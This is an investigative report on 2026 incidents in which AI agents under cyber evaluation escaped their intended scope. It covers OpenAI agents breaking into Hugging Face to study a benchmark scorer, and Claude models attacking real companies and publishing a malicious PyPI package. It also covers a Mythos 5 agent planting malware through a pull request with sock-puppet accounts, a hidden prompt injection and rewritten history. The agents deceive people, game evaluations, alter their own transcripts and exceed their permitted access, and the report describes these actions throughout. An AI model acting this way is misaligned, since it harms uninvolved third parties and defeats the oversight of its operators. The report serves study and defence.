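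Much of the material was encoded. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had collected. Hatagale writes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the agents had leaked their own encryption key across the logs, and that Hugging Face found about four times as much once it had the key.

Hugging Face already knew who was behind the intrusion and why when it wrote this account. In its notice of 16 July, it had mentioned a research harness but no benchmark or motive. Eleven days later it called the whole intrusion an attempt to cheat on an evaluation. A reader can't tell how much of that judgment came from the logs and how much from OpenAI. At the time, noze found nothing in the timeline that contradicted OpenAI's explanation, but pointed out that no outside forensic team had confirmed it. OpenAI has since said it hired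 advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate the key findings of its own investigation.

### What lay in public, and when anyone found it

HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes two of the public repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen data. HiddenLayer found the repositories through its monitoring during the intrusion, listed 544 objects in them and retrieved 510. The objects cover eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July, when the agents were extending their control fastest. Hugging Face had also sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, whose subscribers can still get them. HiddenLayer published its analysis on 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement, and relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts for the events surrounding the files.

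In early August, Boyd Kane, a researcher who evaluates language models, described another source of evidence in a post on the forum LessWrong. A public archive on Hugging Face regularly copied the configuration files of uploaded datasets, and it had copied some of the agents' malicious files. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found them for Kane in about a day, with almost no interference from safety filters like those that had blocked Hugging Face's own analysis. One file contained an instruction to download and run a program from OpenAI's Artifactory server.

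This clue is stronger than the hostname alone, which Hugging Face had found in its own investigation, because the attacker's program was apparently stored on OpenAI's server. The attacker must have been able to put files there, so it was either OpenAI's own agents or an intruder who had first broken into OpenAI. If the archive had copied the file before 21 July, anyone who opened it would have had good reason to call OpenAI.

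Finding the file in time would have been difficult, though. Kane recognised the material because it matched details that Hugging Face had published on 27 July and OpenAI had given in its Black Hat talk. Before the announcement, an outsider would have had to search an archive of dataset settings without knowing which accounts, names or tricks to look for.

The largest find came last, on 25 September, in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. At first the agents could only load web pages, not send data to them. They got round this partly by creating almost a million short links, each holding a fragment of code and the address of the next link. The investigators, some from a start-up whose product OpenAI's agents had tried to use in June, followed these chains and rebuilt more than 80,000 payloads. One of the first chains they decoded contained a program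 for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's Artifactory. Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched its own findings. It had known that the agents used link shorteners but had not known about this list, which had stayed online for more than two months.

All three analyses came after OpenAI's announcement, although the agents had put the material online in July. They support an attribution that had already been made.

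### Traces that suggested a test

Most of the traces have both an innocent reading, in which the operator never meant to break into Hugging Face, and a hostile one.

The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, though their access would have let them look at much more. The datasets' names and files suggested that they held challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and the related benchmark CyberGym. This choice makes it more likely that the agents were taking a test and looking for help with it, but it doesn't rule out theft. ExploitGym uses real vulnerabilities, so its solutions are working exploits that a criminal might want. A dishonest developer could also use them to inflate a model's scores.

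Besides customer content, the agents took four private code repositories, production credentials and limited internal data, and ran code on 41 dataset-server workers, according to OpenAI. They also read an internal database, although noze notes that network records rule out bulk copying. The list of customer datasets alone would have made the intruder seem much more selective than it was.

Another trace, the use of dry runs in the company's cloud account, is weak evidence of good intentions. Cloud providers let customers make some requests as a dry run, which checks whether the caller has permission but changes nothing. Hatagale reports that the agents made every destructive cloud request this way, and takes it for deliberate restraint. It may have been, but a ransomware gang would also want to know what its stolen credentials allowed before it did anything likely to be noticed. Hatagale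 adds that access controls denied every real change in the cloud account, which suggests that the agents did attempt some. Inside the clusters, where they had the permissions, they made real changes. For example, they put a set of privileged programs on eleven machines, and the programs came back when someone deleted them.

The agents labelled their work openly. A program that Kane recovered sent its results to a web address containing the abbreviation "c2", and other scripts had the same abbreviation in their file names. A contestant in a hacking exercise has no reason to disguise such things, whereas a criminal usually does. But some of these labels were inside encoded files that a defender had to unpack first, and human hackers can be careless about names too. Labels can also make authorised work look criminal. Swarm traces found an agent that referred to server resources and credentials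 as "LOOT", but authorised penetration testers use the same slang.

The public storage is somewhat better evidence. A thief who means to sell stolen credentials has reason not to leave them where others can take them, but the repositories that HiddenLayer found contained a cloud credential that worked until 00:13 on 12 July and that anyone watching could have used. The intruder may have been a thief who accepted this risk to hide among Hugging Face's normal traffic, but it would have been a strange risk to take, because one stranger with the same credential could have raised the alarm.

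The submissions to the evaluation are stronger evidence than any of these, because an ordinary thief has nowhere to submit an answer. A criminal could have disguised a theft as a capture-the-flag exercise, but producing these records would also have required giving the agents something that looked like a scorer. Hugging Face probably had the submissions by 16 July. They would have supported a guess that someone was running a hacking benchmark, but would not have shown who, because ExploitGym is an academic benchmark that other developers use.

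### Traces that looked hostile

HiddenLayer found that the agents had built their own system for encrypting stolen secrets and the results of their reconnaissance, and had rewritten it across four generations of tools. They sent status messages unencrypted. The encryption may have been meant to conceal a theft, but agents that keep their results in public also need to stop strangers from reading them and automatic scanners from spotting a stolen token and cancelling it. HiddenLayer calls the encryption of secrets consistent, although it could read working credentials in the same repositories.

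The agents' movement through the network looked like a professional intrusion. According to Hatagale, they went from one container to administrator rights over several clusters in about thirteen hours. Much of this depended on one credential that Hugging Face had shared between clusters and given far too much access by mistake. Any intruder would have used it. Agents looking for test material had a reason to search widely because they did not know where it was kept. HiddenLayer recovered a program that searched an entire cluster for the names of the benchmark and of the group behind its grading service.

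That explains only some of the breadth. HiddenLayer also found tools for listing everything in the cloud account and for examining stored copies of disks, and a change to a container image whose purpose it could not determine. It concluded that the toolkit looked no different from that of an intruder with much wider aims.

The VPN, which the agents joined with a stolen key, raises a similar problem. Hatagale counts 181 enrolments, while noze gives 181 as the number of devices the agents could reach. The agents set the VPN software to keep its identity only in memory and to send no logs to its maker. The first setting may have been a convenience, since an agent in a short-lived sandbox has little use for files that outlast it, but the second is harder to explain innocently.

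Some conduct looks deceptive whatever the operator intended. Swarm traces reports that agents tried to delete evidence of their exploits and ignored clear signs that the data they were copying was sensitive. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, with a description that falsely made it seem harmless. Hugging Face's staff were the natural audience for that description. If they had found it, they would have been right to conclude that the intruder was trying to deceive them, but it would have been a mistake to attribute that intent to the operator.

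### What the tools showed about their author

HiddenLayer found it useless to judge this intruder by the best tool it left behind, as analysts often do. On the same day, the agents produced sound encryption from standard libraries, a hand-built signature check, and an eight-line program for stealing credentials with almost no error handling. They built the same login procedure at least three times. They also ran one exploit against six copies of the same service within six minutes, with the same result each time.

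HiddenLayer described the intruder as very capable, but with a poor memory and no coherent strategy. It listed several possible explanations, among them sandboxes that reset between runs and many copies of a model working in parallel, and said the files were not enough to determine which was right. OpenAI's records showed that the sandboxes had reset between runs and that many copies had worked in parallel.

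The repetition may also explain the "decoy activity" in Hugging Face's first notice. Analysts who assume one intruder with a plan may mistake thousands of pointless actions for a deliberate distraction, when some could be agents repeating one another's failures. By Hatagale's count, only 56 of the recovered actions, about 0.3%, copied data out.

Nothing in the tools identified the model. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the attacking agents to an internal OpenAI research model that the company did not intend to release. Outsiders had no other examples of its work for comparison, so they could not have identified it even from a distinctive style.

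### Test solutions or the scorer

Hugging Face concluded, "as far as we were able to infer", that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions to avoid solving the tasks. This was a natural conclusion from five datasets that seemed to contain solutions. OpenAI likewise reports that the agents expected Hugging Face to host solutions and other material for their tasks.

Wijk and colleagues could check this explanation against the agents' written reasoning, and they reached a different conclusion. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the assigned vulnerability, which nobody had intended. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks. They had no valid solution to steal, and many were already confident of that.

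Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task, so they did not need to steal the flags either. They held back from using them because they had read about the second stage of scoring in the ExploitGym paper and expected to fail it. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

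The agents broke into another company to learn about a check that OpenAI had not included in its version of the test. A correct flag would have been enough to pass.

The files found in public fit this explanation fairly well. HiddenLayer recovered five files that the agents had copied from Hugging Face's systems, left over from an earlier security evaluation of an AI agent. They included the verifier's feedback, the agent's private notes and its raw transcript. Someone who only wanted answers would look for the finished exploit, while feedback and transcripts are more useful for studying how the marking works. Agents also searched Hugging Face's internal Slack for information about their evaluation, according to Swarm traces. But neither find rules out that the agents were looking for solutions, and HiddenLayer says the files can't show motive.

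The 700 agents may not have shared a single motive. Early on, some had asked for published material about the exercises, which could have served either purpose. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack quickly joined in. These agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers. Some were carrying out assignments from other agents, so the idea of targeting the scorer was not their own.

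The dispute does not change the attribution, but it could affect where a defender looks. An agent looking for answers will probably stop when it finds them, while one studying the scorer has reason to keep searching through chat messages, old runs and grading services.

The investigators had far better access than a victim could expect. They had some 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. Their access grew over three visits. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a second set of 1,196, selected more broadly, which partly overlapped with the first. The investigators estimate that the final collection covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.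 They could not run the main model or take data directly from OpenAI's systems.

The investigators also could not read most of the material themselves, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. These reading agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One summarised the disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies, but they are not confident they would have caught any. Their main finding about motive is more reliable than the individual anecdotes, because most of the work on the message board in the day and a half before the attack was about fooling the evaluation.

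### Checking the intruder's own records

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Because a transcript may include the intruder's own changes, investigators have to check it against records that the agent could not write.

Hugging Face did something like this when it matched the logs from Modal with its platform records. It had much less to match for 9 and 10 July, when most of the activity was on other companies' machines. Its own records were not completely safe either, because the agents had administrator rights over several of its clusters from the evening of 11 July. OpenAI had a similar problem because it copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the systems that held it. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try and fail to delete messages. They think it unlikely that the agents changed the copy in any important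 way, but cannot rule it out.

Records held by third parties are harder for an intruder to reach. HiddenLayer's monitoring catalogued the two repositories during the attack, and the short links stayed online although the agents tried to remove traces of their work. The agents wrote these files too, so the files can show which programs the agents had prepared but not whether each one ran. HiddenLayer also cautions that examining files cannot by itself prove where they came from. Hugging Face's confirmation in September helped establish their origin, because it matched payloads outsiders had collected independently with evidence from the company's own investigation.

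## Anthropic's three intrusions: tests wrongly believed to be offline

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests it had believed to be offline. Anthropic found out first, by reading old transcripts. By the time of the disclosure it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. In OpenAI's case, Hugging Face had noticed the intruder more than a week before OpenAI recognised its own agents.

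### How the tests came to be online

Irregular, a security company that tests unreleased models for several AI developers, had built the exercises. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it could get online by a different route in each exercise. In one, the model's own container had a direct connection. In another, Claude found credentials inside the exercise and used them to reach the internet after about 30 actions. In the last, the machines Claude had to attack were online, and it could reach the internet through them.

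According to Anthropic, neither company knew about the connection until July. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post-mortem from August, helps explain how the two could misunderstand each other about it. Irregular considers controlled internet access essential to some tests because real attackers use the internet, so a connection was not by itself a sign of a problem. A typical job involves thousands of simulations and a deadline of two or three days. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with the customer.

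CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* (Johnson, 2026) makes two claims in its headline that need correcting. Irregular used the phrase "human oversight" for one mistake, failing to notice that a made-up company name matched a real domain, but the headline applies it more widely. None of the models had to break out of a sandbox, although the headline calls the incidents escapes.

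Irregular itself makes the other claim, tracing the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its incidents involved a different one. Anthropic's account is more convincing because it describes three different tasks, and the matching name explains only one of the intrusions.

### The company with the matching name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It took about 1,800 actions against the intended machine without success. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with almost the same name, whose web application was on the public internet. Anthropic dates the earliest of the three incidents to April, and this was probably it, since Opus 4.7 is the oldest of the models involved.

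In four runs, Claude stole login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious damage of the three incidents. In the most aggressive run, Claude downloaded all the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account.

To the company, this would have looked like the work of a data thief who also did some damage. The one odd clue was a set of user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Claude came across during the attack and which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind. CTF usually stands for capture the flag, so an investigator might have guessed that a contestant had strayed from an exercise. Working out whose exercise would have been much harder, because Claude had chosen this company through a coincidence that only someone who knew Irregular's scenario could have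 recognised.

That run's attack ended when the company's server stopped responding, and Anthropic does not explain why. The attack may have broken something, or somebody may have shut the server down because the company had noticed a problem. Two of the three organisations had detected nothing, but Anthropic has not said which two, so it is unclear whether this company was one of them.

### The package on PyPI

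Claude Mythos 5 had to hack another fictional company. It found setup instructions for the company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Claude decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, and wait for the fictional company to install it. Anthropic thinks the exercise's designers may have intended some version of this solution, though not on the real PyPI.

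Publishing on PyPI requires an account with an email address, and the email providers Claude tried required a phone number. Claude looked for a free number, then tried to pay for one with payment credentials and cryptocurrency it hoped to find. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. By the time it published the package, it had taken about 1,400 actions. Anthropic gives no date for the run.

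The package stayed online for less than an hour and ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its credentials during this process, and Claude used them to enter the company's live database. Many reports repeated the number 15, which readers could mistake for the number of break-ins. Anthropic has not named the company. Sharma (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Incident* the next day that it was not StepSecurity, a supply-chain security vendor, and that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing.

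According to Anthropic, PyPI's automated security systems removed the package. This is the only known sign in the three incidents that anyone classed the activity as malicious at the time. In its April report on attacks through two other packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx, PyPI (2026) explained one such mechanism, in which reports from a pool of trusted reporters carry extra weight and can trigger an automatic quarantine. If the same mechanism removed Claude's package, the report may have come from one of the companies whose scanners ran it. PyPI removed the package fairly quickly compared with LiteLLM's malicious version, which stayed up for two and a half hours.

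PyPI's systems correctly classified the package as malware, and that would have been equally correct if a criminal had written it. A registry can remove malware without knowing who published it, and nothing suggests that PyPI tried to identify the publisher before Anthropic contacted it and supplied the indicators.

The scanning company would have had more reason to investigate if it had noticed the intrusion. It runs malware every day, but the malware's author doesn't normally log in to the company's database afterwards. It would probably have concluded that a criminal was collecting credentials through the registry. The package's name might have misled it further. Someone who publishes a package under an unknown name usually expects a particular organisation to install it, so an analyst could have spent a long time looking for an intended victim that did not exist.

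### The scan of 9,000 targets

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, was working on its exercise as intended when the target machine disappeared, because it had been set to run for only 24 hours. The model went looking for it, reached the internet and spent a long time testing whether what it had found was real. It decided that it was inside a complete replica of the internet. In its written reasoning, the model mentions June 2026 as the date, the best available clue to when this happened.

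The model then scanned about 9,000 targets, assumed that some of the machines near its old target were other contestants' exercises, and tried to break into several. It broke into one company's application using SQL injection (a well-known way of inserting commands into a database query) and a debug page that exposed credentials. It downloaded files and installed a script to control the machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

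Most of the 9,000 would have seen only a scan, which any machine on the internet receives all the time. The company that Claude entered would have found that an intruder had installed a way to return and then gone quiet, which is how criminals who sell access to other criminals behave. Claude had stopped because the company was not part of its task, as it wrote in the transcript, but nothing on the company's machines would have shown this.

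### What a search of old transcripts can find

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found suspicious runs the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By Friday it had identified the three incidents, and on Monday it notified Irregular and the organisations.

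This method reverses the usual order of an investigation. The operator starts with a complete record of what its agent did and looks for a victim, so it doesn't need a complaint to begin. Anthropic could read the names of the systems Claude had entered, whereas in the Hugging Face case the two companies had to compare credentials and hostnames before they realised that they were investigating the same intrusion.

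Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that the search had left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found in them a fourth intrusion that had taken place in January.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it another machine's network address. The model concluded that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this. It tried to abort seven more times. Between attempts, it reached a third party's machine, took an administrator's password from a file, changed settings and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

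Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude read those and found the same four incidents but nothing else as serious. Anthropic already knew about all four when it started, so the scan is better understood as a check for other incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* wrongly says that the scan was needed to find the four.

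The result is somewhat reassuring about Anthropic's own records. The company reported no other cases "of similar or worse severity", so there may have been less severe ones. The method also relies on an AI to read the records, and an agent's reasoning can mislead it. Anthropic tested this with a monitor that it uses to look for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and results, the monitor flagged about half. The large scan still found the Mythos 5 run despite this weakness, but a reviewer should read the commands separately from the explanations.

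A search also depends on accurate transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's agents had altered theirs, but Anthropic saw no attempt by Claude to hide evidence.

BTW Media warns against dividing the six runs found in July by 141,006 to get a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, exercise and opportunity to reach the internet. Irregular gives its own rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. It says such cases are hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, and an attack on the wrong machine may come only after hundreds of steps.

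The search does show how long spillover can go unnoticed. All seven runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and nobody intervened. The January intrusion stayed unknown for about seven months. AISI, by contrast, caught its own incident within three days because its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Any developer that has run similar tests without monitoring them or reviewing the transcripts afterward can't say much about whether its agents stayed inside the test environment.

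### The same fault at OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic told Irregular about the fault on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. In a statement on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) said that one of its models had attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. The model had used a basic vulnerability and credentials that it found. It, too, had been told that it had no internet access. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still going on. In the same statement, OpenAI mentioned AISI's test, in which its GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

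Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August. Willison quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation". The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) reports that Irregular told Reuters this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed.

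Other reported details of Meta's case did not come from Meta. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) says that the company did not identify the model, and credits The Information with the name. Mann's report in The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, also says, citing one unnamed person, that the model changed the victim's internal systems. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) treats the model's name as part of Meta's disclosure. The name may well be right, but an investigator should record it as press reporting.

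Irregular says that models from several of its customers had gone after the same domain, which might explain the "ctf" accounts that Opus 4.7 found there. If that is right, a full investigation by the victim would have had to identify several operators, because different entries in the same log would have led to different AI developers, none of which knew about the others. An analyst could easily have mistaken the models for one persistent attacker, since they all came from the same exercise and were looking for the same thing.

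Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not break into anything, though it often appears in lists of these incidents. The account comes from Frontier Security, an American research company, not Moonshot. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Frontier Security ran the test itself on free sandbox software from AISI. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) wrongly places the tests in the UK. The sandbox blocked most websites but left GitHub reachable. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* quotes a passage from Frontier Security's report, according to which the model noticed this, copied the benchmark's official repository and read the solution. GitHub would have seen somebody download a public repository. Kimi K3 cheated on a test, which the tester's network settings allowed, but there was no victim and so nothing to attribute.

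### How far the models were at fault

In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their conduct fits what their developers intend. There is a good case for this view, since none of the intrusions would have happened without the open connection. The prompts also contained a false statement and set no boundaries, and three of the four models had lost their target or could not solve the task on it. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run and gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used the command every time, within four turns of losing its target.

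If the error were purely human, though, a model should have stopped once it learned it was on the real internet. Anthropic tested this for all three models in replays with altered evidence.

| Model and moment | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the PyPI plan | Signs that the site was real | Acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, as without the change |
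| Mythos 5, same experiment | Plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never used the original route to publish |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | Record of a long-established business | Engaged with the site in 67% of replays, against 69% without the change |
| Opus 4.7, same moment | Banner forbidding access | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7, same moment | Operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
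| Internal research model, on recognising a real company | None | Stopped within ten turns in 5.5% of replays |
| Internal research model, same moment | Statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | Stopped in every replay |

The results for Mythos 5 are the strongest evidence against an honest mistake. With the added signs, it acknowledged at the moment in the table that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it carried on just as often. Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to fresh copies of the model that had no task to finish, and they correctly judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly said that the systems were real for about 1% of its actions.

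Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. It rarely questioned this assumption, but it usually stopped the attack when there was a clear sign that it lacked permission. A sentence in the prompt stating which systems were in scope might therefore have prevented the worst of the damage, so the case for human error is stronger here than for Mythos 5.

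The replays in the table also suggest that it was mostly luck when Anthropic's newest model stopped on its own after recognising a real company. In July, Anthropic had found this encouraging and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better.

Comparing models is another way to test whether human error alone caused the intrusions, since any model put in the same position should then make the same mistake. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved outside its boundaries. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the test tries to provoke such behaviour and a model that takes the exercise for a simulation is right. Those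 reasons less easily explain the difference between the models. Irregular's figure also suggests that human error was not the only cause, since most runs in its environments never touched an outside system.

Part of that difference comes from a decision Anthropic made about training. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake and thinks it probably made the model's behaviour worse. So people contributed to the intrusions by producing a model that was inclined to carry on, as well as through the network setting. None of this suggests that Anthropic wanted to enter anyone's systems, so for attribution the operator's intent is the same as it was in July, but the account of the agent's conduct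 is considerably worse.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, in which other AI models graded many of the results. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check that run. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR gets transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with its investigators.

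## The UK AI Security Institute's test: agents given the live internet on purpose

On 4 August 2026, five days after Anthropic's disclosure, AISI reported that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, whereas Anthropic had believed its tests were offline.

### An open connection and a hard task

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI describes the test as a single challenge, while the passage Willison quotes from its technical report describes two, presumably one for each range. Virtual machines kept the agents apart from AISI's other systems. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools.

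*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's October study of the incident, reproduces an edited version of one agent's notes. The agent had to get through three connected, simulated company networks and read a flag on a web server in the last one. The notes list some machines as off limits, all of them inside AISI's environment. AISI had set no rules for the internet, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed any.

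AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against comparing the models by these totals, because most of the actions came from one agent following one plan. It is fairer to compare the share of runs that included unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%, and in 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This comparison is still rough because AISI has not shown that the two models faced the same conditions.

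The network worked as AISI intended, but in a number of runs a mistake in the task prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the agent's scope. These mistakes probably contributed to agents going out of scope, since Anthropic's models had also done so after losing their targets. They can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of scope even when they had all the instructions they needed.

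### The pull request

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 could not find a way into the range and searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. According to The Hacker News, it found a developer's repository whose name matched a keyword from the range's theme. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain appeared in the range's record of recent address lookups. Neither developer was connected to AISI. The agent decided to plant malware in the second developer's program and wait for a machine in the range to install the update. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches a victim through software the victim already trusts.

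The agent first sent the maintainer a bug report from its third GitHub account. GitHub had immediately suspended the first two for using disposable email addresses. The report described a plausible fault, named functions from the program's code, and asked the maintainer to run a short script to reproduce the problem. The script would have installed the agent's C2 program. The report also contained a hidden comment with instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read it, a technique known as prompt injection.

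The agent then submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the code that the maintainer can accept or refuse. The change fixed a real bug but also hid a program that would fetch malware. The program was designed not to run on the project's automated test system, where somebody might have noticed it. If the maintainer had accepted the change, it would have infected the computers of other people working on the code and of anyone who later downloaded the installer.

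A bystander on GitHub warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent said the code was accidentally left over from development and rewrote the history of its changes to remove the evidence. It used a second account to pose as a user of the software who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, then thanked that account from the first. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the agent timed these endorsements to look independent and also emailed developers under false names. It went through three versions of the malware, replacing each one after somebody caught it. After 34 hours, the maintainer closed the pull request without accepting the change.

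A GitHub user also ran code from one of the agent's malicious bug reports inside an isolated container. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the agent briefly had full control of the container. The agent tried to secure lasting access and watched for GitHub credentials, but got none. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

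### How a human attacker compares

The best-known human attack of this kind was on XZ Utils, a compression library found on most Linux systems. An account named Jia Tan began contributing useful work in 2021. In 2022 other accounts, which nobody has tied to real people, complained about slow maintenance and pressed the maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan gained permission to publish releases, and two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor. The engineer Andres Freund found it while looking into slow logins.

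Mythos 5 used most of the same methods as Jia Tan, including honest work as cover, invented people applying pressure, and malware built to avoid notice. The main difference was that whoever ran Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust, while the agent asked a stranger to accept its code within days of creating its account. The agent had no reputation to lose, and it had no reason to wait because it was working within a single run.

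The agent's choice of target was also odd. Compromising XZ Utils gives an attacker a route into servers all over the world, but the agent picked a hobby project whose releases had only a few downloads each. A criminal might attack such a project to reach one particular user. The maintainer would have struggled to identify that user here, because the machine the agent was trying to infect was in AISI's range and did not run the program.

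### What could have told the maintainer

Haste and a poor choice of target might have suggested an AI agent, but not a test. Anthropic (2026) describes an earlier case in which an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun, with no criminal purpose, published a personal attack on a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib who had rejected its pull request. But that agent had not hidden malware in its contribution, and a maintainer who found malware would reasonably have suspected a criminal first.

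The bug report contained one strange clue, the script's address. According to the agent's notes, the script was on the agent's own machine, which accepted no connections from the internet, so the maintainer's computer probably couldn't have fetched it. An attacker who wants to infect strangers normally puts the malware where they can reach it. The address made sense only if the victim was on the attacker's own network, and the agent believed that the maintainer was an AI program running inside the range. An analyst could have worked this out, but would more likely have taken the address for a mistake. The agent must have found a working address at some point, because it controlled the bystander's container.

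The malware did not reveal who was behind it, because it came from Mythic, a free command-and-control framework that penetration testers use and criminals can download. The maintainer could not see where the accounts connected from. GitHub could, but according to the agent's notes, a working account reached GitHub through a commercial proxy. The machine behind the proxy was in Amazon's London region, where anyone can rent one.

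There was better evidence of an exercise elsewhere on GitHub. In other runs, agents that AISI had meant to keep separate found each other there and shared credentials. One wrote rules for the others in a public repository, telling them how to avoid using up a shared request limit and asking for any solutions they had found. Chaos Labs counted 145 repositories created by an agent in one of these runs. Anyone reading the messages could have guessed that several agents were attempting the same challenge. But the maintainer would first have had to connect those accounts with the ones on the pull request, and would still not have known whose challenge it was.

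In practice, the maintainer could learn the source only from AISI. Before publishing its report on 4 August, AISI told GitHub what had happened, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. The maintainer had not needed to know the source to make the right decision, because the code was malicious whoever had sent it and refusing it was enough.

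### The alert and the search afterwards

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get round GitHub's restrictions. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It also cut off internal access to its most capable models.

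The response was fast, but detection depended partly on luck. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and nobody was watching the evaluation itself. An agent that never tried Tor might have carried on for longer. AISI now monitors evaluations as they run, and staff must justify internet access instead of getting it by default.

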